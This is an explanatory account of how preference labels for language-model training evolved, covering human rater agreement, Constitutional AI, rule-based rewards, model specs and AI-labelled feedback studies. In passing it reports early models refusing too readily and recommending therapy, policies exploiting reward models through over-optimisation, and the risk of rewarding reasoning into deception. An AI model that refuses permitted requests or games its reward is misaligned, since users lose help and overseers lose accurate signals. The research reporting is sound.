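Screening raters for agreement with researchers, as OpenAI did, raises measured agreement, but there is only weak evidence that this explains the gap between OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's. Anthropic's figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected were unrepresentative because their reward model also did worse on them than on the full test set. The tasks also differed, and Nakano and colleagues counted a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement, which the summarisation project did not.

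InstructGPT provides a more direct test of screening, and the screened raters agreed with each other less often than the unscreened ones. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. The difference is well outside the margins of error of about 1.5 points, and Ouyang and colleagues do not explain it. Screening was also meant to select raters who were good at noticing harmful text, and it may have done so, but agreement rates do not measure that.

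Later projects ran into the same limit. According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), it was standard to screen raters by their agreement with each other and with experts. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, required candidates to get at least nine out of ten easy comparisons right and recruited 16 of the 50 people tested. These raters still agreed only 67% of the time on average. Screening with easy comparisons removes careless raters, but it does not make the remaining raters agree on close ones.

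Anthropic's labels were useful despite the low agreement. Its largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it was trained on the workers' labels. This can happen when many of the workers' errors are random and cancel out over thousands of labels, though habits that the workers share do not cancel out. For example, workers often preferred replies containing broken web links. Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts thoroughly.

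### How a small team becomes part of the specification

When a few people supply most of the labels, their personal preferences no longer average out. Five people supplied half of WebGPT's data, so if one of them liked bullet points, the reward model might score answers with bullet points higher. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept their team small because it was easier to communicate closely with a few people working full-time. They acknowledged that the resulting model was aligned to a particular group. The raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

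To see whether the reward model had learned only the quirks of its own raters, the researchers divided the raters into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out and 72.4% on the groups used in training, so most of what the model learned carried over to new raters. The unscreened raters also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the others did. All these raters came from the same vendors, so the results don't show whether people outside this workforce would make the same choices.

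The researchers also shaped the labels by writing the instructions and ruling on difficult cases. They told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same rater could choose different answers in the two stages without changing their mind. The instructions also told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the researchers suspect this is partly why the model hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately.

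Anthropic's harmlessness data shows how much can depend on the wording of the question. Workers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and, at each turn, chose the *more* harmful of two replies, which then continued the conversation. This worked well for finding weaknesses, but the researchers also used the data for training, with the other reply treated as the better one. That reply was often only the less bad of two poor ones in a conversation that was already going wrong. The data therefore contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request, such as explaining the problem and trying to talk the person out of it. Refusing was easy to learn and scored well, and some early models recommended therapy at any sign of unhappiness. Higher agreement between workers would not have fixed this problem, which Bai and colleagues attributed to the design of the data collection.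 They recommended that others ask workers to choose the better reply.

Asking a narrower question can also make raters more consistent. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Part of the original disagreement was apparently about how to weigh the two. With separate labels, the developer makes that decision instead of the rater.

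Meta collected separate labels for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), it excluded any comparison in which a rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer answer. It also trained its reward models partly on public datasets, including OpenAI's summary comparisons, the WebGPT data and Anthropic's conversations, so the choices of Anthropic's small group of workers influenced Meta's models too. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, found no comparable account of how preference data was used in the follow-up work to Llama 2.

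### Why the labels had to be renewed

For Llama 2, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, more than eight times as many as Anthropic. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers from different versions of the model, and said how much better their choice was. Meta collected the labels in weekly batches and used them to train five successive versions of the chat model. Before each round of training, it gathered new comparisons of answers from the latest versions to keep the reward model accurate as the chat model changed, much as the Atari researchers had gathered labels throughout training.

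Anthropic tested the value of fresh labels in a controlled experiment. For about five weeks, it had retrained its models roughly weekly and had workers compare the new models' answers. The researchers then trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 labelled comparisons each. One used only labels on the original model's answers. The other used equal parts of those labels, labels on answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and labels on answers from the retrained models. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. Since both policies used the same number of labels, the improvement must have come from which answers the labels covered, and perhaps also from the newer labels being more accurate, because the workforce changed during the project and the researchers thought its quality had probably improved.

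Renewal becomes harder as the policy improves, because raters increasingly have to choose between two good answers. Anthropic's final reward model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time on answers from the original model, 70% on the selected answers and 67% on answers from the retrained models. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model matched raters' choices 81% of the time when the raters called an answer "significantly better", but only 55% when they called the difference negligible or were unsure. Three raters comparing finished chat models also agreed with each other less when the models were close in quality.

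The same decline had already appeared in the summarisation project. Two raters agreed about 71% of the time on summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate people, and about 60% of the time, with a margin of error of 6 points, on summaries from the version trained on comparisons. Under the independent-error model, 60% agreement means each rater is right about 73% of the time. With 72% agreement, a majority of three raters is right in 92% of cases, but with 60% agreement it would take nine raters to do as well.

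## 2022: written principles replace labels for harmlessness

Models trained on Anthropic's first harmlessness labels refused too readily, and fixing that with raters would have required new instructions and another round of labelling. In *Constitutional AI*, which the company published in December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues instead trained a chat model without any human labels for harmlessness. They wrote two lists of 16 principles, one to guide a model as it rewrote its own answers and the other to guide a model as it chose between pairs of answers. They called the principles, together with a few worked examples, a constitution.

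### Critique and revision

The process starts from a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF on helpfulness labels alone, so it usually complied with harmful requests.

1. The model answers a prompt that tries to draw out something harmful. Asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. The researchers add an instruction, drawn at random from the first list, to point out what is wrong with the answer. The model writes a critique, in this case that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
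3. They add a matching instruction to rewrite the answer, and the model writes a revision that advises against the hack.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with freshly drawn principles until they have four revisions.
5. They fine-tune a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

The team did this for 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of them in earlier attempts to provoke Anthropic's models, and a language model wrote the rest.

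The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Bai and colleagues describe many of the critiques as inaccurate or overstated. Small models revised better after writing a critique, but large models did about as well without one. One sample begins with a question about stealing from a grocery store. The first revision says that theft is unethical and illegal, and suggests food banks. The fourth critique says that mentioning illegality may be too intense for young children, apparently because the principle drawn for that step was about children, and the fourth revision no longer mentions the law.

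This stage mainly prepares the model for reinforcement learning. It is needed because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already gives sometimes, and the original model rarely answered harmful requests harmlessly.

### From a principle to a soft label

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model, the "feedback model", judges them. The feedback model is normally a pretrained model with no chat training. It receives the conversation, one principle drawn at random from the second list, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and an unfinished line to complete with A or B. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

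A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation, so the researchers can record how strongly it leans towards each letter. If m(A) and m(B) are the two probabilities, the label is

q = m(A) / (m(A) + m(B)).

This is a *soft label*. A rater's choice enters training as a 1 or a 0, while q can be anything in between. The reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, learns to predict q. The standard loss for such a target is

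loss = −q · log σ(d) − (1 − q) · log σ(−d),

where d is the score gap r(A) − r(B). The loss is smallest when σ(d) = q, so a soft label of 0.55 calls for a gap of 0.20 points and a soft label of 0.80 for a gap of 1.39.

Soft labels, which record the feedback model's probabilities, worked much better than hard labels, which record only the answer it rated more probable. Bai and colleagues suspect that this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that when the feedback model gave an answer a 70% chance of being better, it was right roughly 70% of the time. Calibration may help because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model learns the gap between two answers from how often each is preferred. When many people judge close pairs, their votes split, so the reward model learns a small gap. With hard labels, every pair at 55% is recorded as a clear win, so the reward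 model learns a large gap even though the feedback model rated the answers almost equal.

The team also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the judge writes out its reasoning before it chooses. They used the helpful chat model as the judge here because it reasoned better in writing. Writing out the reasoning made the judge more accurate but left its probabilities poorly calibrated. The reasoning usually ended by naming the better answer, so the judge then gave that answer a probability close to 1 whether the case was easy or hard. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses.

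To correct this, the researchers clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly and a range of 40% to 60% helped more, so they used the narrower one. Clamping greatly reduces the score gap for confident labels. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.60 points, which at β = 1 would lead the optimal policy to favour the winning answer 99 to 1 over a rival that was equally likely before training. A label of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of 0.41, which lowers the ratio to 3 to 2. Clamping a fully confident label to 0.60 has the same average effect as flipping 40% of such labels at random.

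Clamping does not recover the lost information about which cases were close. Averaging the results of several chains of reasoning for each pair could have recovered some of it, but would have taken several times as much computation. The team did average five samples when it tested the judge's accuracy, and found a small improvement.

### What people still supplied

Only the harmlessness labels came from a model. The reward model, which Bai and colleagues call a hybrid, learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so about 43% of its data came from people. The model that wrote the critiques and revisions had also learned from human helpfulness labels. The researchers expected that a developer could eventually do without human labels for helpfulness too, but they did not try it.

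### How well it worked

The researchers first tested whether language models could recognise the better of two answers, using 438 pairs that they had written and ranked themselves. Models already chose correctly on well over 90% of the 221 older pairs, so the team added 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the largest model, at 52 billion parameters, approached the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The researchers expected still larger models to match them.

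In another, less demanding test, models had to tell harmful conversations from ethical ones. Two people had independently given each of the 254 conversations either the lowest or the highest possible score for harm, so success is weak evidence that the models can judge close calls.

To compare the trained policies, crowdworkers again held conversations and chose between replies from two models at each turn. The team collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models, and converted them to Elo scores. Workers rated the policies trained on AI labels as significantly more harmless than the policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They were also less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Chain-of-thought labels made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

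However, the two kinds of policy were trained on labels made under different instructions. The human harmlessness labels came from the earlier project, whose workers were not told to mark down evasive replies and often rewarded them. In the new tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer a reply that explained its objection over one that merely refused, if both were equally harmless. They therefore judged the human-labelled policy by a standard that its original raters had never applied. Several of the principles behind the AI labels, by contrast, discouraged preachy or over-reactive answers. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the new instructions probably lowered the human-labelled policy's scores.

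Two other results suggest that evasiveness accounts for much of the difference. The team trained a model to predict, on a scale from 0 to 4, how harmful workers would find a whole conversation. By this measure, both kinds of policy became steadily less harmful during training. The researchers also compared sample answers and judged the chain-of-thought policy "similarly harmless but significantly less evasive". The experiment shows that training on a model's labels can produce a policy that people like under a new standard, but not whether a model labels better than people given the same instructions. Researchers began to test that in 2023.

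AI labels did not prevent over-optimisation either. Policies trained for too long became harsh or added stock reassurance to their answers. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Anthropic's earlier models had a habit of recommending therapy, and a published sample does the same in reply to a racist question about Asians. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers. This seemed to help, though they judged it by reading samples and give no measurement.

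### Anthropic's reasons

Bai and colleagues wanted to learn whether AI could help people supervise other AI systems, which would matter most once models outperform their raters. They also wanted a model that explains its objections instead of refusing, training goals that outsiders could read, and a quicker way to change those goals.

The experiment supports the last of these most directly. The researchers could edit a sentence and have the feedback model relabel the same pairs.

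Sparing people from harmful text was a lesser consideration. Bai and colleagues raise it only near the end of the paper, where they call the task of workers who try to provoke models "rather unsavory". In Anthropic's earlier project, the same workers also compared the replies, so automating the comparisons removes part of their exposure. But the new method still used prompts that such workers had written. Bai and colleagues also see a danger in needing fewer people, because developers may release systems that nobody has observed closely enough to notice how they fail.

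### Is a short document more transparent?

Written principles can make training more transparent, because anyone can read 16 sentences and object to them. Developers often keep labels private, and even when they publish them, nobody can read tens of thousands of choices and work out their combined effect. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles ad hoc and recommend that a wider group of people rewrite them.

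The reward model is trained on the feedback model's choices, not on the principles themselves, so the paper describes the procedure as distilling "LM interpretations" of them. The feedback model learned how to interpret the principles from its training text. One principle asks for the response that sounds most like a peaceful and wise person such as Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. Two models could reasonably apply this to the same pair of responses and choose differently, so replacing one feedback model with another could change the labels even if the constitution stayed the same.

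Using a single feedback model as the judge also turns a questionable interpretation into a bias, because the model applies it to every comparison. Drawing a different principle each time still leaves the same model judging every comparison, although the researchers found that mixing principles gave more robust scores than using a single one.

Human raters also worked from written instructions, and researchers could not see how each rater understood them, as InstructGPT's excessive hedging suggests. An AI judge is easier to examine in one respect, because a researcher can change a single word in a principle, rerun the same comparisons and count how many labels change, without wondering whether the raters were tired or had learned from the first round.

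The judge's written reasoning is weaker evidence of how it interprets a principle. Inaccurate critiques often still led to better answers, so they can't fully explain the improvement. Bai and colleagues warn that handing supervision to AI may obscure how decisions are made, and present chain-of-thought reasoning as a partial remedy.

The constitution therefore shows what the developer intended more clearly than what the model learned. It records only part of that intention, since no comparable list explained the human raters' choices about helpfulness.

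### From principles to rules and policies

OpenAI's rule-based rewards left less to the judge's interpretation. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke the desired behaviour into narrow statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology or that it judges the user. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from a reward model trained for helpfulness. They chose the weights so that answers were ranked in the order the written rules required for each type of request.

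The judge no longer has to weigh an apology against a lecture. The method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with not refusing safe requests, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The paper argues, much as Anthropic did, that raters without precise instructions can teach a model to be overcautious or judgmental, and that changing the policy may mean labelling the data again.

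*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI gave the written standard to the model being trained as well as to the judge. The researchers showed a model the relevant human-written safety policy along with each prompt and had it reason about the policy before answering. This produced example answers without human writers, and a judge model that also had the policy text selected the good ones. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned a model on the selected examples, so that it learned to recall the rules by itself. During reinforcement learning, the judge scored the answers against the policy but did not see the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning directly could encourage a model to write deceptive reasoning.

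OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists deliberative alignment among the techniques that help but do not fully solve the problem. A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

### The constitution and the Model Spec in 2026

Anthropic's constitution was once a short list, but the version published in January 2026 is 84 pages long, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Anthropic replaced most of its standalone principles with explanations because it had come to believe that a model needs to understand the reasons for a rule to apply it sensibly in unfamiliar cases. It kept a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on giving significant help with a biological weapons attack.

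Anthropic states that Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses, and that this data can help train later models. This use of rankings resembles the second stage of the 2022 method, but Anthropic does not explain in the announcement how Claude makes the rankings, how many there are or whether the company trains a reward model on them. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority, says all other training should be consistent with it, and warns that Claude's behaviour may still fall short of it.

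The change in length also affects the argument about transparency, because an outsider can learn far more about Anthropic's reasons from 84 pages than from 16 sentences but will find it harder to predict how a judge would weigh all those reasons in a particular case. According to the preface of *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility.

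OpenAI writes its equivalent, the Model Spec, mainly for people. It sets out which instructions a model should follow when they conflict, along with firm limits and adjustable defaults. OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec and evaluates them against it, but calls it "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves out the training recipe. OpenAI thus documents that judges use the Spec as a standard in evaluation, but says much less about how it is used to produce rewards.

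In that evaluation, a grader model decides whether an answer complies with the Spec. Researchers wrote the test prompts with help from models such as GPT-5, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. OpenAI found that grading became more accurate when it added a short rubric to each prompt, although in theory the Spec alone should be enough. In one rubric, for example, the ideal response is a single haiku and nothing else. Developers also use such rubrics in training. Researchers can also use the rubrics to check whether a model interprets the Spec as they intended, which is a direct test of the problem that Constitutional AI had raised.

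OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company is exploring new ways to teach models these values and has promised to publish results later.

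Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance for developers on writing such documents and identified eight open problems. Examples can narrow the range of interpretations by showing a reader or a judge how a principle applies. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, argues that many of OpenAI's new examples are too easy to teach the model or the reader what to do when values conflict, because several considerations already point to the same answer.

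## 2023 and 2024: human and AI labels tested in the same pipeline

Anthropic's experiment with written principles left open whether a model labels as well as people do, because the people and the model had followed different instructions. Lee and colleagues at Google ran a cleaner test. They took comparisons that people had already judged, had a model judge the same pairs, and kept the rest of the training the same. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. OpenAI and Anthropic had collected the human labels for earlier projects.

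### The same pairs, labelled twice

The AI judge was the large version of PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time. The policies and reward models started from the extra-small version. The researchers labelled each pair of answers in three steps.

1. The judge received a description of the task, the post or conversation, and the two answers, numbered 1 and 2. For summaries and helpful replies, it first wrote out which answer was better and why.
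2. The researchers recorded the judge's probabilities for "1" and "2", as Anthropic had done for its two options.
3. They repeated the procedure with the answers in the opposite order and averaged the two results into a soft label.

Step 3 guards against a judge that favours an answer because of its position. Suppose the judge always gives the first answer 80%. Answer A then gets 80% in one pass and 20% in the other, so the averaged label is 50% and the reward model learns to score the two answers equally. The pair provides no information about which answer is better, but it does not train the reward model to prefer the worse one.

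The smallest judge failed to give a useful preference on many more pairs than the others. On summaries, it preferred the same position in both passes 56% of the time, compared with 21% for the small version and 18% for the large one. It also matched the human labels least often, at 62.7%, compared with 73.8% and 78.0%.

Lee and colleagues compared the AI judge's 78.0% agreement with human raters to the 73% to 77% agreement between people in OpenAI's summarisation project. This makes the judge look better than it should, because they had kept only the comparisons on which the human rater was highly confident, which are easier to judge.

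The wording of the prompt mattered less than the size of the judge. The best prompt for each task beat simply asking which answer was better by less than three percentage points. Having the judge write out its reasoning usually helped. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness, and eight of them lowered the judge's agreement with human labels on summaries to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 randomly sampled chains of reasoning lowered agreement by two to five points, whereas Anthropic had seen a small improvement from averaging over five.

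### Equal on two tasks, ahead on the third

To compare the finished policies, the researchers collected about 2,000 sets of answers and had three human evaluators judge each set. For summaries and helpful replies, the evaluators ranked the answers from best to worst without ties. The baseline is the starting model before reinforcement learning. The figures in brackets are estimates of the result if the answers had been equally long.

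| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled policy preferred to baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human-labelled policy preferred to baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI-labelled policy preferred to human-labelled policy | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

Policies trained on human and AI labels did equally well, within the precision of the test. About half of their apparent gain over the baseline on summaries came from length. Both wrote summaries of a little over 160 characters, while the baseline averaged 132.

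To test harmlessness, evaluators marked each reply separately as harmful or harmless instead of comparing pairs, because the replies in many pairs were equally safe. They judged 88% of the AI-labelled policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled policy and 64% for the baseline. Adjusting for length widened the differences slightly. But a policy that refused every request would score close to 100% on this measure, and harmlessness training had easily led to refusals in Anthropic's early models. The result therefore shows that the AI labels made the policy safer, but not how they affected its usefulness.

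Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were also more than ten times cheaper than human ones, so equal quality was enough to make them attractive. Combining the two brought no benefit. In summarization, the policy whose reward model was trained on both human and AI labels beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, which is not a significant difference. Extra labels mainly reduce noise, and the human dataset already contained about 92,000 comparisons. The researchers did not try adding far more AI labels than human ones, which the low price makes possible.

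### Scoring answers without a reward model

The judge in the main experiment was much larger than the policy, so the policy might have improved only because a more capable model was guiding it. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summary experiment with the extra-small model as the judge. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large judge. This is surprising, because the small judge matched people on only 62.7% of comparisons. It may be partly because the judge's errors cancelled out over many labels, as the errors of Anthropic's workers seem to have done. The reward model trained on the small judge's labels matched people 66.4% of the time, although on a different sample.

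They also tried removing the reward model. In this version, called direct RLAIF, the judge reads each answer during training and rates it from 1 to 10. The reward is the average rating weighted by the judge's probabilities,

s = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10),

rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A judge that gives 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8 produces a score of 7.1 before rescaling.

Scoring answers directly with the judge removes the step of turning labels into a reward model, and any errors that step introduces. It also keeps the reward from becoming outdated as the policy changes, but the judge must run on every answer. With the same extra-small judge, evaluators preferred summaries from the direct-scoring version to those from the version with a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length.

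For helpful replies, the same model served as both the judge and the starting policy, and evaluators preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. No stronger model was involved in the rewards, so the model must have been able to recognise better answers than it usually wrote.

### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

In the appendices, the researchers tested each reward model on human labels held back from training. The reward models trained on AI labels predicted these human labels less accurately on every task than those trained on human labels, yet they produced policies that were as good or better.

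| Task | Reward model trained on human labels | Reward model trained on AI labels | Evaluators' view of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | no difference |
| Helpful replies | 76.0% | 67.8% | no difference |
| Harmless replies | 72.1% | 69.7% | AI-labelled policy more harmless |

Higher reward model accuracy also did not lead to a better-rated policy when both sets of labels came from AI. A reward model trained on labels from the bare prompt predicted human choices 77.9% of the time, and one trained on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning did so 74.2% of the time. Evaluators preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time (55% after adjusting for length).

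The two summary reward models started from different versions of PaLM 2, but this explains little of the gap in their accuracy, because switching versions changed accuracy by only about one percentage point. Random errors in the held-out labels cannot explain the gap either, because such errors make gaps look smaller. If 17% of the held-out labels on summaries were wrong, as the agreement rate in OpenAI's project suggests, the true accuracies would be about 94% and 87%, further apart than the measured ones.

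The evaluation may have been too imprecise to detect a difference between the policies. If a comparison used 500 sets of answers, the margin of error would be about 4 points in either direction. This could explain the ties on summaries and helpfulness, but not the harmlessness result, where the less accurate reward model produced a significantly better policy on the measure used.

A more promising explanation is that the accuracy test favors reward models that have learned the habits of particular raters. The held-out labels came from the same raters as the human training labels, so a reward model trained on those labels scores higher for predicting the raters' quirks. New evaluators do not share all of these quirks, so they do not rate a policy higher for matching the ones they lack.

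A separate experiment supports this. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model only on scores from OpenAI's GPT-4 and another on the same scores plus three collections of human preferences. Adding the human data raised accuracy by 4.3, 7.2 and 5.3 points on held-out labels from those three collections, but by only 0.1 points on the WebGPT labels, which were not in the training data. So most of what the reward model learned from the human data was specific to each collection. Some of it may have been familiarity with the type of text, but that cannot explain Lee and colleagues' result, because they trained both reward models on the same text.

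They do not report how well each reward model predicted their evaluators' rankings, which would have tested the explanation directly.

Three other explanations remain untested:

- The AI labels were soft and the human labels were not, so the AI-trained reward models may have learned better-sized gaps between answers, which affect the policy but not the accuracy figure. Training on AI labels rounded to 0 or 1 would show whether this mattered. It probably does not explain the reversal between the two prompts, since both produced soft labels.
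- Accuracy on old pairs may not reflect accuracy on what the policy writes during training. Testing this would require human labels on answers sampled along the way.
- The researchers picked the final version of every policy, including the human-labelled ones, partly by having a language model compare candidates with the baseline. They also read about a dozen examples. This may have removed versions that had gone wrong and hidden differences between the reward models. It also means that the human-labelled policies were not entirely free of AI judgment.

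A reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels poorly predicts small differences between policies. Lee and colleagues conclude that the best way to test a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate that policy.

### Simulating raters, including their mistakes

Whereas Lee and colleagues wanted labels good enough to replace human ones, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford, aimed to imitate human labels, including their mistakes, so that researchers without a labelling budget could compare training methods and expect the same ones to perform best with real raters.

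For comparison, the researchers collected human labels on 10,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions. They recruited 34 candidates on Mechanical Turk and kept 16, all of whom had agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. They later dropped one rater who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, so GPT-4's labels helped determine which human raters were kept.

A single GPT-4 prompt matched the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, almost as often as another human rater did (66%). But GPT-4 was far too consistent to simulate human raters well. One human judgment differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, while one GPT-4 judgment differed from the majority of three other GPT-4 judgments 10% of the time.

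To add variation, the team first built 13 simulated raters from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, using different prompts and examples. Two of the raters had instructions to prefer long or short answers. Using this set of raters increased variation from 10% to 26%. For the training labels, the team then replaced a random half of the choices with coin tosses, which reversed about a quarter of all choices and increased variation to 43%.

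The variation in the labels affected training. Human labels and the noisy simulated labels both led to over-optimisation, whereas with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, quality kept rising for as long as the researchers measured it. With those GPT-4 labels, sampling 1,024 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward also looked much better than reinforcement learning, but this did not hold with human labels.

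Most of this effect came from randomly reversing some of the labels. Training on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt caused over-optimisation when some were reversed, whereas training on the 13 raters' unreversed labels did not. Of the reversal rates the team tried, 25% was the lowest at which quality fell.

Noise therefore does harm in practice even though it tends to cancel out, because with 10,000 comparisons enough of it remains in the reward model for a policy to exploit. It is not the only cause of over-optimisation, however. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even with a gold model that made no random errors, so a consistent judge probably delays over-optimisation instead of preventing it. The fact that quality did not fall with GPT-4 labels is also weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged the result. If the policy had learned to exploit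 GPT-4's biases, its score would have kept rising.

Human evaluators provided a check on this. They compared answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

| Training | Preferred by people to text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning on single-prompt GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| No preference training | 44% |
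| Reinforcement learning on noisy simulated labels | 43% |

The most realistic simulation of human raters did not help train a model that people would like, and the consistent judge was clearly better. Human labels did best, whereas Lee and colleagues found that human and AI labels tied. The 5-point lead over GPT-4 labels is about two standard errors. The people who judged the results also came from the same small group that had labelled the training data, which favours human labels if the raters share habits.

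AlpacaFarm's simulated ranking of eleven systems closely matched the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match, or 0.94 when counting only the systems the team had trained. The training settings carried over less well. The team used a drift penalty ten times as large with human labels as with simulated ones.

### A stronger judge or a stronger teacher

Many open models of the time first imitated answers written by one AI model, the teacher, and then trained on preferences from another, the judge. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that the judge was usually stronger than the teacher. Typically, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and GPT-4 judged. Any improvement in the second stage might therefore come simply from exposure to GPT-4, which the model could also have got by imitating GPT-4's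 answers.

Researchers used several methods to train open models on about 46,000 prompts that people had written for ChatGPT. In the two-stage method, a model first imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. For most models, this beat imitating GPT-3.5 on all the prompts by more than 10 percentage points. But imitating GPT-4 on all the prompts did as well as the two-stage method or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, adding the preference stage helped little or not at all. The results were similar when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4.

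Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simplified example in which a teacher and a student choose among 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One copy of the student learns to imitate 500,000 of the teacher's answers. Another learns from 500,000 pairs of its own answers, judged without error. The first copy ends up with better answers on average, even though its teacher is imperfect. Preference training can do little for good answers that the student almost never gives, and hardly any of them appear in the reward model's training data.

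This reverses one of the original arguments for collecting comparisons, which was that people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. A language model can easily write a good answer, and comparing two can cost more than writing one because the model has to read both. When a stronger model is available, its answers may therefore be more useful than its judgments.

However, nobody checked this finding with human evaluators. GPT-4 scored the models that had imitated it, and Dubois and colleagues had found that simulated raters favour answers from their own model, which would inflate the imitation models' scores. The preference-trained models also had an advantage, because the same model judged both their training and their results. It is unclear which effect was larger.

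The criticism applies only partly to Lee and colleagues. They did not test whether the extra-small model could have done as well by imitating the large one. But human evaluators still preferred the result when a model served as its own judge and so had no stronger teacher to imitate. The criticism also does not affect their comparison of human and AI labels, since both policies started from the same baseline.

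### AI labels in open models

Companies could pay for human labels on the scale of Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons, but most academic and open-source developers could not. Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI judgments, to fill this gap. For each of 63,967 prompts, they collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

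To reduce erratic scoring, the researchers gave GPT-4 a written description of what each score meant, showed it all four answers to a prompt together, and required it to explain its scores. In a separate step, GPT-4 read each answer individually, wrote a critique of it and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

To check the judgments, three students compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, so random choices would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. A policy trained with the dataset had similar overall win rates with both kinds of judge, 67.3% according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to the students, but there were large differences in opposite directions on individual sets of prompts. GPT-4 put the policy's win rate at 61.0% on one set and 57.1% on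 another, while the students put it at 46.3% and 68.1%, respectively.

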